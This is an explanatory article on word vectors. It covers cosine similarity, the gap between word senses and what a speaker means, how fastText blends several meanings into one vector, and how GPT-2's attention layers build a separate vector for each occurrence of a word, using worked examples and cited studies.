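# Contextualised word embeddings, word meaning in context and speaker intent

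## What do word vectors, word senses and speaker meaning refer to?

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer program. Programs learn these lists from large collections of text, and the usual methods give similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. Older methods such as word2vec and fastText give each spelling a single list, whatever sentence it appears in. Language models are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 compute a new list for each occurrence of a word, based on the word and its context. Linguists and psychologists use these newer lists to measure what a word means in a particular place. Some also treat them as an approximation of what the speaker had in mind, which is a stronger claim. How far it holds depends on which of several things one calls "meaning".

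### Vectors and cosine similarity

In this setting a vector is just an ordered list of numbers, such as [442, 8, 2]. The simplest way to get one for a word is to count its neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, count how often a few words stand near others in text from Wikipedia. Part of their table looks like this:

| | pie | data | computer |
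|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector for the word on its left. Such rows can be read as evidence about meaning because of the distributional hypothesis, which says that words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Zellig Harris, J. R. Firth and other linguists put it forward in the 1950s. Harris wrote in 1954 that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their environments. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with "ongchoi" (water spinach), a word few English readers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, will guess that it is a leafy green without having seen the plant.

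To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them, which they call cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is found by multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For "digital" and "information", the dot product is 5×5 + 1,683×3,982 + 1,670×3,325, or 12,254,481. The lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.996. For "cherry" and "information", the dot product is 40,716 and the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018.

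Dividing by length matters because frequent words have large counts and therefore long vectors, so the dot product alone favours them. By dot product, "cherry" is closer to "information" (40,716) than to "strawberry" (26,520), only because "information" is so common. The cosine of "cherry" and "strawberry" is above 0.999.

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Counts are never negative, so the cosine of two count vectors cannot fall below 0. The vectors in current use are shorter and denser. Most older systems with such vectors use between 50 and 1,000 numbers per vector. A program learns these numbers instead of counting, and no single number has a clear interpretation. Some are negative, so cosines can be as low as −1.

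The cosine between two word vectors measures how similar the words' surroundings are, and the result depends on which surroundings are counted. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, who trained vectors on different widths of neighbouring text. With two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five words on either side, they were Dumbledore and Malfoy. Both results are reasonable, but only the first consists of words similar in meaning to "Hogwarts". A high cosine is therefore a clue about meaning that still needs interpreting.

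### Types, occurrences and subword pieces

"Word" can mean a word type, which is an item of vocabulary, or an occurrence, which is one use of that item at one place in a text or conversation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence about a picnic that has 16 occurrences but only 14 types, because "the" appears three times. Shakespeare's works contain about 884,000 occurrences of 31,000 types.

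New word types keep appearing however much text one collects, so no fixed vocabulary of whole words is ever complete. Language models therefore read subword pieces, each of which may be a whole word or only part of one. English words often stay whole, but words in other languages are split more. In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers split into 27 pieces.

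Linguists have long used "token" for an occurrence of a word, but engineers now mostly use it for a subword piece, such as "-ing". A "token-specific" vector in a linguistics paper is therefore one vector per occurrence. The terms "occurrence" and "subword piece" avoid the confusion.

A static embedding is one fixed vector per word type, so it has to cover all of the word's meanings. *The realization of tones in spontaneous spoken Taiwan Mandarin* (2025) gives the examples of English "bank" and Mandarin *shuǐpíng*, which can mean a horizontal position or a person's skill. A contextualised embedding is a vector for one occurrence of a word. The language models discussed here are transformers, neural networks that process a text in successive steps called layers. Each layer gives every subword piece a new vector. To get a single vector for an occurrence, researchers therefore have to choose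 a layer or average over several, and combine the pieces if the word has more than one.

### Homonymy and polysemy

Words like "bank" have more than one meaning, which is the reason for wanting a separate vector for each occurrence. Linguists distinguish two cases, homonymy and polysemy. In homonymy, one form has unrelated meanings. *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024), a survey of linguistic, psychological and computational work, gives the examples "match" (for lighting a fire, or on a football pitch) and "bat" (the animal, or the piece of sports equipment). In polysemy, one word has related senses. A school can have a brown façade, ban light-up sneakers and win the play-offs, where "school" means a building, an administration and a sports team, all aspects of the same thing.

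Linguists call polysemy regular when the same shift from one sense to another recurs across many words. "Chicken" can mean a bird or its meat, and "beer" can mean a drink or its bottle, as in "he peeled the label off his beer".

Polysemy is far more common than homonymy. Haber and Poesio cite estimates that about 4% of English words have unrelated meanings and that 40% of frequent English words are polysemous, and several scholars think that practically every noun, verb and adjective is polysemous to some degree. The labels apply to pairs of interpretations rather than to whole words, since one word can show both kinds of ambiguity. The financial and river meanings of "bank" are homonymous, and the financial meaning is also polysemous because it can refer to the company or to one of its branches.

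The border between homonymy and polysemy is gradual, and better dictionaries would not make it sharp. People disagree about whether two meanings are related, and they sometimes invent a history to connect them. Real history doesn't help much, because the derivation of many words is unclear and nobody has a principled answer to how far back to look. Relatedness also comes in degrees. The mouth of a river is related to the mouth in a face, but less closely than a school building is to the school as an institution. When researchers ask people to label senses, the labels agree less for polysemous senses than for homonymous meanings, as one would expect if many cases have no clear boundary.

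Many tests of word vectors compare them with a dictionary's list of senses. WordNet, the list that computational researchers use most, generally has separate entries for related meanings as well as unrelated ones. If the vectors for two related uses of "school" are close together, they may not match the list but still represent the word fairly well.

### Expression meaning and speaker meaning

A dictionary sense is a matter of convention, but people mean more than their words conventionally do. Expression meaning is what a word or sentence means by convention, apart from any particular use. Speaker meaning, also called "speaker intent" or "intended meaning", is what a particular person means by a word or sentence on one occasion. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (Westera and Boleda, 2019) credits the philosopher Paul Grice with establishing this distinction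 and uses it in an argument about what word vectors model. English uses the verb "mean" for both kinds of meaning, whereas Dutch uses *betekenen* for sentences and, for speakers, *bedoelen*, which contains the word for "goal".

In Westera and Boleda's example, "The red cat is chasing a mouse," the cat may have ginger fur or be covered in red paint, and the mouse may be an animal or a computer accessory. In the right context, the sentence could even describe a red car driving behind a motorbike. Convention rules out many interpretations, but it does not determine which of these a speaker means.

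Context determines what a speaker means by a word. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) distinguishes linguistic context, such as the earlier conversation, from extralinguistic context, which is who the speakers are and the physical and social situation they share. The paper borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to his workmates. By convention the word names a piece of stone, but on the building site it means that somebody should bring him one. A transcript of the shout would contain the word but not this extralinguistic context.

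### Four levels of meaning in one question

Chuang, Bell and colleagues (2025) give a more everyday example in *Word-specific tonal realizations in Mandarin*, a study of pitch in conversation. A speaker asks "Do you fancy a coffee?" while thinking of an espresso, and the listener pictures a cappuccino, but the two ideas are close enough for the conversation to carry on without trouble. Chuang and colleagues use the example to defend a lenient way of scoring their model. They argue that it is reasonable to give the model credit for finding the right word, because human listeners do not arrive at exactly what the speaker has in mind either.

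The example is also useful for asking what a vector for "coffee" might capture. There are at least four candidates:

| Level | In the coffee question | What a listener mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The word | "coffee", as opposed to "tea" | its sound or spelling |
| The sense | the drink, as opposed to the plant | the neighbouring words |
| The thing in mind | an espresso | knowledge of the speaker, or an earlier remark |
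| The purpose | an invitation | the form of the question and the situation |

The word belongs to expression meaning, while what a speaker has in mind and their purpose belong to speaker meaning. The sense is harder to place because convention supplies the possible senses, but the speaker picks one on each occasion. Westera and Boleda therefore count the choice between the two senses of "mouse" as speaker meaning. Chuang and colleagues decline to draw a neat boundary between what words mean and what people mean by them in context.

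A static embedding identifies a word but doesn't distinguish between its uses. Contextualised embeddings also identify the word. When Chuang and colleagues plotted such vectors for occurrences of several dozen Mandarin words, the occurrences of each word formed a separate cluster. So if the vectors predict something about how people pronounce words, they may do so only because they identify the word, in which case a plain list of words would work as well. A within-word permutation test can check for this. The experimenter shuffles the vectors among occurrences of the same word, so that each "coffee" gets the vector of some other "coffee", and reruns the analysis. If the prediction is just as good, there is no sign that the vectors contributed anything beyond the word's identity. If it gets worse, differences between occurrences contributed to the original prediction.

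Neighbouring words are often enough to identify a word's sense. In "Do you fancy a coffee?", the words before "coffee" make the drink a more likely meaning than the shrub. However, which neighbours a model can use depends on its design. GPT-2 computes a word's vector using only the left context, the text before that word. It therefore gives "coffee" the same vector in "Do you fancy a coffee?" and "Do you fancy a coffee table?", although a reader who finishes the sentence can tell the two uses apart.

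Identifying what a speaker has in mind is a different sort of problem. Suppose two people type the same question after the same earlier text, but one wants an espresso and the other a cappuccino. A model that receives only the text computes identical vectors for both, so no later analysis of the vectors can tell them apart. More text sometimes helps, for instance if it shows that one of them has just been complaining about milk. Often the evidence was never in the text, and a colleague who has gone to the same café with the speaker for years will do better than any reader of the transcript.

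The purpose is not necessarily the hardest of the four to recover. People so often use "Do you fancy a…" to make an offer that even a stranger could probably recognise the invitation from those words, without knowing which drink the speaker had in mind. But the purpose belongs to the whole question, so the vector for "coffee" alone is an odd place to look for it. The purpose can also go beyond the offer. If a manager asks the question straight after a bad meeting, the point may be to talk privately, which the listener would work out from the meeting.

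## How does fastText represent a word that has several meanings?

fastText computes a word's vector from its spelling and nothing else, so "bank" has one vector however many things it means. That vector blends all the word's uses in the training text, and the commonest use dominates. Piotr Bojanowski and three colleagues at Facebook introduced the method in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016). It extends skip-gram, one of the two methods in word2vec.

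### Learning from neighbouring words

Skip-gram learns vectors by predicting, for each word in a text, the words within a few places on either side. In "She paid the cheque into the bank on Friday", with a window of two words, "bank" forms four training pairs, with "into", "the", "on" and "Friday". Each word type has one vector as the centre word and another as a neighbour. Researchers usually keep the centre vectors and discard the others.

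Predicting a neighbour outright means computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary, which can run to millions of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with a cheaper exercise, negative sampling. For each real pair the program draws a few random words and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. For a centre word w, a real neighbour c and random words n₁ to nₖ, it adjusts the vectors to increase

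log σ(s(w, c)) + log σ(−s(w, n₁)) + … + log σ(−s(w, nₖ))

The score s is the dot product of the centre vector of w and the neighbour vector of the other word. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 3 gives 0.95. The first term grows when the real neighbour scores higher, and the others grow when the random words score lower. "Bank" and "lender" both occur near "loan" and "interest", so training raises their scores with the same neighbour vectors, and their own vectors end up pointing in similar directions.

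Mikolov and colleagues found that two to five random words per pair are enough for a large text. They draw each word in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. They also skip most occurrences of very common words, because nearly every word appears near "the". At their usual setting, the program drops about 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text.

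### Building a vector from spelling

Word2vec stores a separate centre vector for each word type. fastText assembles it from parts. It marks the beginning and end of the word with angle brackets, then takes every sequence of three to six characters, and the whole word as well. For "bank" this gives ten sequences:

| Length | Sequences |
|---|---|
| 3 | `<ba`, `ban`, `ank`, `nk>` |
| 4 | `<ban`, `bank`, `ank>` |
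| 5 | `<bank`, `bank>` |
| 6, here the whole word | `<bank>` |

The brackets keep the word "bank" apart from the same four letters inside "embankment". Each sequence g has its own vector z(g), and the score of a word with a neighbour c adds up the contributions of all the sequences G(w) in the word:

s(w, c) = Σ z(g) · v(c), summed over every g in G(w)

Adding the dot products gives the same result as adding the vectors z(g) first and taking one dot product, so the word's vector is the sum of its sequence vectors. A training step that raises the score of "bank" with "cheque" changes all ten of the sequence vectors for "bank". This also changes the vectors of "banks" and "banker", which each contain six of the same sequences.

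The version of fastText in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) adds the whole-word vector to the average of the sequence vectors. To save memory, fastText hashes the sequences into a limited number of slots, so unrelated sequences sometimes share a vector. *Memory-Efficient FastText* (2025) removes these collisions and still cuts memory use fivefold on a large Chinese vocabulary.

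Sharing parts between words helps most with words that are rare in the training text. For example, the vector for "circumnavigation" can draw on what was learned from "circum" and "navigation" (Athiwaratkun, Wilson and Anandkumar, 2018, *Probabilistic FastText for Multi-Sense Word Embeddings*). A misspelling such as "dogz", or a word that never occurred in training, still gets a vector because it contains known character sequences.

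Their results also show that fastText's gain does not extend to every test. They compared the models' similarity scores for pairs of words with human ratings, using a rank correlation on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. On a set of rare words, fastText scored 48.1, against 35.5 for a model that learned each word separately. On WordSim-353, a general set, fastText scored 73.9 and the other model 78.3.

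FastText also helps with inflected forms. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) tests how well a simple classifier can predict grammatical properties, such as tense and number, from word vectors. The classifier was on average 10.5 percentage points more accurate with fastText vectors than with word2vec vectors. With fastText vectors, it identified which of 14 parts of speech a word belonged to 95% of the time, compared with 22% for always guessing the most common one. It also beat guessing in every category with word2vec vectors, which are trained without information about word endings, so neighbouring words must supply a good part of the grammatical information.

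The sum does not depend on the sentence in which a word appears. "Bank" has the same ten character sequences whether it means a river bank or a savings bank, so both meanings have the same vector. "Time" and "thyme" have the same dictionary pronunciation, although speakers take longer to say "thyme", according to work that *The realization of tones in spontaneous spoken Taiwan Mandarin* reviews. fastText gives them different vectors because they are spelled differently, and the only character sequence they share is `me>`.

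### How the meanings mix

Two meanings in one vector do not combine at random. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the vector of an ambiguous word is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had separately. The weights are the shares of the word's occurrences that use each sense:

v(bank) ≈ p × v(bank, money) + (1 − p) × v(bank, river)

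The sense vectors are hypothetical. They are what training would produce if somebody had labelled every occurrence of "bank" by hand.

The argument starts from a simplified model of text, in which a topic generates each short stretch of words and favours words whose vectors point in its direction. Under that model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. If 80% of the occurrences of "bank" are about money and 20% are about rivers, the average for "bank" is 0.8 times the money average plus 0.2 times the river average. A linear transformation preserves such sums, so the vector for "bank" is the same weighted sum of the vectors the two meanings would have separately.

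To test the prediction, Arora and colleagues made artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words and replaced every occurrence of both with a single invented word, as if "giraffe" and "Tuesday" both became "giraffetuesday". They predicted the invented word's vector from the vectors of the two original words, then compared it with the one that training produced. With ten such pairs, the cosine between the two was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7. Unrelated vectors with 300 numbers typically have a cosine near 0, so even 0.7 is a close match.

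Random pairs imitate homonymy better than polysemy, since the two "senses" are unrelated. For real ambiguous words, the researchers estimated sense vectors from WordNet's definitions and example sentences, then measured how close each word's vector came to a weighted sum of them. The cosines were between 0.72 and 0.76, which is good support but weaker than the random pairs gave. They tested word2vec, GloVe (a static method based on counts of neighbouring words) and their own method, but not fastText. Since fastText learns from the same prediction task as skip-gram, its vectors should mix senses in much the same way, though they are also pulled towards those of similarly spelled words, which the theory leaves out.

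A two-dimensional example shows how mixing senses affects a word's neighbours. Suppose the first number measures how much a word occurs around money and the second how much it occurs around water. The money sense of "bank" is (1, 0) and the river sense is (0, 1). If 80% of its uses are about money, the vector for "bank" is (0.8, 0.2). The table gives the cosine between this vector and the invented vectors of three other words.

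| | Money sense (1, 0) | River sense (0, 1) | Mixture (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| loan (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.989 |
| marina (1, 1) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.857 |
| shore (0.1, 1) | 0.100 | 0.995 | 0.338 |

"Loan" is almost as close to the mixture as to the money sense, while "shore", the best match for the river sense, ranks last. "Marina" is closer to the mixture than to either sense, although "bank" never means anything like a marina. If the two senses had equal weight, the mixture would be (0.5, 0.5) and "marina" would be its nearest neighbour, with a cosine of 1.

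Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and can be fairly close to several groups of words at once, but they can still mix a word's meanings or mostly reflect one of them. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues, 2015) lists the nearest neighbours of some ambiguous words in ordinary skip-gram vectors. The neighbours of "apple" include "pear", "plum" and "macintosh", while the first five for "fox" are all television channels or networks. Mixing meanings also affects other words. *From Word to Sense Embeddings*, a survey by Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018), notes that "mouse" pulls "rat" and "screen" towards each other. In fastText, spelling adds to the confusion. Athiwaratkun and colleagues tested several models, and the one most similar to fastText had one meaning per word. Its neighbours for "bank" included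 "bank-account", "banky" and "banking", but none related to rivers.

### What remains of the rarer senses

A word's vector may still encode a sense that is missing from its list of neighbours. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) used Wikipedia links to assign nouns to 34 broad classes, so "apple" counted as both a food and an organisation. They then trained classifiers to predict a word's classes from its vector alone. Frequent senses were easy to detect, but rare ones were not.

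They also summed separately trained sense vectors into one vector per word, weighting the senses either by frequency or equally. With a neural network as classifier and 300 numbers per vector, the frequency-weighted sums scored 0.752 and the equally weighted sums scored 0.832, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Ordinary skip-gram vectors scored 0.787. Evidently a single vector can hold a rare sense, but weighting by frequency makes that sense hard to find. This difficulty did little harm in five text-classification tasks, presumably because they seldom depend on rare senses.

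Arora and colleagues then tried to separate the meanings combined in a word's vector. A vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so they looked for about 2,000 directions shared by the whole vocabulary and limited each word to at most five. Four of the directions for "tie" had neighbours such as "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "scoreline" and "goalless"; and "wires" and "cables". The fifth had "operatic" and "soprano", which is a mistake, and the researchers say that the last one or two directions are often wrong.

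They also tested whether their program could pick out the senses of an ambiguous word from 20 candidates. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. It did about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers of English. This is impressive for a method that starts from a single vector, but it recovers only a list of senses for the word type. It can show that a tie may be a garment or a drawn match, but not which one somebody meant in a given sentence.

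### One vector per sense

Before models such as GPT-2, the usual remedy was to give each sense its own static vector. Neelakantan and colleagues did this during training. At each occurrence of a word, their program averages the vectors of the surrounding words, picks the sense whose past contexts are most similar to that average, and updates only that sense's vector. For "apple", this produced one vector near "pear" and "honey", one near "microsoft" and "sony", and one near "macintosh" and "pc".

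The program stored three senses for every word because the researchers had set the number at three, so "apple" got both a company sense and a computer sense. Storing a vector for each sense requires deciding how many senses each word has and what they are. Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar note that about 80% of the words in WordNet have a single sense, while some have dozens. Researchers can take the senses from a dictionary instead, but then words outside the dictionary have no entry, and its senses may not be the ones that occur in the text. Neelakantan and colleagues also made a version that adds a sense whenever a context is too unlike the earlier ones, and this version found two senses for "apple". The result still depends on a similarity threshold that the researchers choose, and after training every new occurrence has to be matched to one of the stored senses. GPT-2 doesn't need a list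 of senses because it computes a new vector for each occurrence.

The benefits of sense vectors were also doubtful. Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, found that sense vectors helped with some tasks, such as judging sentence similarity, but not with others, such as sentiment analysis. Some of the gains vanished when a stronger neural network used the vectors.

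Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2018), in *Coming to Your Senses*, then ran a control much like the within-word permutation test. They modified two published methods to assign each occurrence to a random sense, and the improvement on word-similarity tests stayed the same. When they used a text with senses correctly labelled by people, separate sense vectors did slightly worse than a single vector (a correlation of 41.3 against 44.7 on WordSim-353). They argue that splitting a word's occurrences into groups and averaging the results gives a better statistical estimate of similarity, whether or not the groups correspond to meanings. Better scores on such tests are therefore poor evidence that a method has separated a word's senses.

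### Static vectors in 2025 and 2026

Static vectors remain in use mainly because, after training, getting a word's vector takes only a lookup and perhaps a short sum. One example is language identification, the task of working out which language a text is in. According to *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026), several of the best systems are still built on fastText. They average the vectors of a sentence's words, so the score for each language is a sum of contributions from single words, which helps when a speaker switches language mid-sentence. Ambiguous words matter little here because the task hardly depends on meaning.

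fastText is also used for languages with little text. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) trains fastText vectors for languages such as Manx and Uyghur to help extend a multilingual transformer to them. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe because the 2014 vectors had no entry for "covid". With 50 numbers per vector, the new version raised the score for recognising names in 2023 news from 82.1 to 84.6, but barely changed the score on a 2003 test.

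The case for static vectors is more mixed in search and sentence comparison. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) extracts static vectors from a transformer for uses such as processing billions of sentences or running on a phone. *StaRSE* (2026), a static encoder for Russian sentences, also suits systems with little memory or no graphics processor. Static vectors may add nothing when only the quality of the results matters. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) reports that an automatic search for the best combination of several search methods never gave them any weight.

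## How does GPT-2 give each occurrence its own vector?

GPT-2 starts with one fixed vector for each subword piece, much as a static method does. It then passes that vector through layers that mix in information from the text before it, so each occurrence gets its own vectors. OpenAI released the model in 2019 in four sizes. The smallest has 12 layers, about 124 million learned numbers (parameters) and vectors of 768 numbers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, estimate that GPT-2 learned from about 8 billion subword pieces, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1.

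GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, but researchers still use it because anyone can download it, run it on an ordinary computer and record every vector in every layer. They can also compare their findings with years of earlier results. Companies that sell access to their best models normally return text, not the model's internal vectors. Some also sell "embeddings", but these usually represent a whole passage with a single vector. Researchers who study individual occurrences of words therefore need models with public parameters, such as GPT-2 or the newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

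### From text to starting vectors

GPT-2 first splits a text into pieces from a fixed list of 50,257. OpenAI built the list by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that occurred together most often. A piece usually includes the space before the word, so "bank" after a space, "bank" without one and "Bank" are three separate entries.

Each entry has a starting vector, a static embedding that GPT-2 looks up in a table. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that depends only on the piece's position in the text. It has learned 1,024 position vectors, one for each position in the longest text it can process at once. These vectors help it distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that static methods such as word2vec ignore word order.

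The shared starting vector is useful for experiments. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, collect uses of one word from different subjects, such as electric current, a current account and an ocean current. These uses should all start from the same vector apart from position, so any separation between the subjects in later layers has to come from context. But their search ignores capital letters, and GPT-2 gives "Current" at the start of an article a different starting vector from "current". The manual recommends plotting the starting vectors first, which would reveal the problem.

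### Attention and feed-forward steps

Every layer has two steps. In the first, attention, each piece takes in information from other pieces. GPT-2 multiplies each piece's current vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update "bank", it takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key for "money". The higher this score, the more of the value for "money" goes into the new vector for "bank".

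For piece i, the weight on piece j is

weight(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d)

where the sum runs over piece i and all the pieces before it, and d is how many numbers a query has. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing too large when queries are long. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. Together these two operations are the softmax function. The output for piece i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all pieces at once, the formula is

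Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the successive pieces. GPT-2 sets the score for every later piece to minus infinity before applying the softmax, so later pieces get a weight of zero.

This can move a word's vector towards one of the word's meanings. Suppose, for example, that each vector has two numbers, the first for money and the second for water. "Money" is (2, 0), "river" is (0, 2) and "bank" starts at (1, 1), halfway between them. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the three matrices leave vectors unchanged, so each vector serves as its own query, key and value, and that "money" is the only earlier word that matters.

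The score of "bank" with "money" is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2, and its score with itself is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. Equal scores give equal weights, so the output is 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). GPT-2 adds the output of each step to the existing vector for "bank", which gives (2.5, 1.5). If the earlier word is "river", the same calculation gives (1.5, 2.5).

In the second layer, "money" has become (4, 0), because it comes first and could attend only to itself. The scores for "bank" are now 10 with "money" and 8.5 with itself. Dividing by √2 and applying the softmax gives weights of 0.74 and 0.26. The first layer moved "bank" towards "money", so the second layer gives "money" more weight and moves "bank" further.

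| | "bank" after "money" | "bank" after "river" | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| After one layer | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.882 |
| After two layers | (6.11, 1.89) | (1.89, 6.11) | 0.563 |

In the real model, no single number stands for money or water, and the matrices come from training. The smallest GPT-2 also runs 12 attention calculations, called heads, side by side in each layer. Each head has its own matrices and produces 64 numbers per piece. The model joins the 12 results into one list of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another learned matrix and adds the result to the piece's vector.

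The second step in each layer, the feed-forward step, handles each piece separately and can transform the information that attention has just brought in. It expands the piece's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, reduces the result to 768 numbers and adds it to the vector. GPT-2 also rescales the vector before each step.

After 12 layers, each piece has 13 vectors to choose from, counting the starting one.

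### Words that come after the target

Just as GPT-2 computes the vector for "coffee" before it reads "table", it computes the vectors for "bank" in "The bank was steep" from "The" and "bank" alone. It doesn't change them when it reads "steep".

Unlike GPT-2, Google's BERT, released in 2018, is trained to predict hidden pieces of a text from the pieces around them (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2026). Its attention step therefore gives weight to pieces on both sides, so "steep" can change the vector for "bank". *When Only Time Will Tell* (2024) measures how much later words matter by giving BERT increasingly long beginnings of the same sentence. Adding the next word moved a word's vector in BERT's last layer by an average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) of 0.34 to 0.39, depending on the type of sentence. The word after that moved it by about 0.1, and later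 words mostly by less.

In GPT-2, information from "steep" goes into the vectors of "steep" and the pieces after it. Attention can draw on "bank" when GPT-2 computes the vector for "steep", so that vector can reflect the combination of the two words. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) reports a related pattern in the language models it examined. In the lower layers, more of the knowledge that a text supplied about an entity was in the pieces that named it, and in the upper layers more of that knowledge was in other pieces.

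A model could deal with a misleading beginning in at least two ways, which *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) calls repair and reanalysis. In repair, at the later pieces, the model chooses among the readings that earlier pieces already represent. In reanalysis, it ignores those readings and works out the sentence afresh from neutral information, such as which words occurred. Either way, the model may have settled on the right reading even though the vector for "bank" doesn't reflect it.

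One way round this is to write the sentence twice and take the word's vector from the second copy, where the whole sentence appears to its left. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu et al., 2024) tested this with Llama 2, which also uses only left context. The task was to decide from two vectors whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. Repeating the sentence raised the best layer's accuracy from 62.9% to 68.4%. However, repeated sentences are unusual text, and the vectors may partly reflect the repetition.

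Whether using only the left context is a defect depends on what the vector has to represent. A listener who has just heard "The bank" has not yet heard "steep", so the left context is a reasonable approximation of the listener's evidence. But the speaker usually knows which kind of bank they mean before saying the word, and the rest of the sentence may be the only written sign of it.

### How the last layers drift towards the next word

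Training adjusts GPT-2 to give a high probability to the piece that comes next. The model rescales the vector from the last layer, computes its dot product with the starting vector of each of the 50,257 pieces, and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax. After "She opened a bank", the last vector for "bank" should therefore have a high dot product with the starting vector of "account". Training doesn't reward similarity to the starting vector of "bank".

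In the earlier layers, attention also uses the vector for "bank" to update the vectors of later pieces, so it helps if the vector still carries information about which word it represents and what that word means. The last layer's vectors serve only to predict the next piece, but they keep some information about the current word because each step adds to the vector instead of replacing it.

Liu and colleagues' results with Llama 2 fit this account. With repeated sentences, Llama 2 did best on the word-meaning task at layer 7 of 32 and got worse in higher layers. BERT, which learns by predicting the hidden word itself, did best at layer 22 of 24. They also tested the vector of the piece just before the target word. Its accuracy rose steadily with depth, as expected if the upper layers increasingly represent the coming word.

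Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the smallest GPT-2's vectors for two uses of a homonym across 167 pairs of sentences. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the two vectors. They also applied the model's final prediction step to each layer's vectors and measured how far the two sets of next-word probabilities diverged, on a scale where 0 means they are identical.

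| Layers | Cosine distance between the two uses | Divergence between next-word predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Early (0–3) | 0.069 | 2.08 |
| Middle (4–8) | 0.215 | 10.70 |
| Late (9–11) | 0.167 | 16.45 |

In the late layers, the two vectors become more alike by cosine while the predictions from them continue to diverge. To check that the late vectors still mattered, the researchers replaced a word's vector in one sentence with the same word's vector from the other sentence. After a swap in the late layers, about 96% of GPT-2's top ten next-word guesses matched those for the sentence the vector came from, compared with about 34% after a swap in the early layers. Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 gave similar results. A small cosine distance in a late layer therefore does not show that a model treats two uses alike.

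These numbers are harder to interpret because GPT-2's vector for a word reflects only that word and the words before it. One of the paper's pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Neither sentence has a clear clue before "bank", so the distance between the two vectors reflects the difference between "The" and "I need to go to the" rather than a choice between the two meanings. The swapping experiment includes the example "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", where GPT-2's vectors for "bank" are identical, so swapping them changes nothing. The researchers kept only pairs with clearly different next-word predictions, which would exclude this one if they compared the predictions at "bank". Other pairs do have a clue before the word, such as a "grizzly bear" and someone who "couldn't bear" her grief.

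They ran a control for position, but only in Llama 3.2. They reordered sentences, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and compared the vectors for the same word. In the middle layers the median distance was 0.223, compared with 0.546 for the homonyms. Word order and position therefore do not account for the whole distance between homonyms, but the control does not show how much of the rest comes from meaning and how much from other differences in the preceding words.

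### Which layer to use

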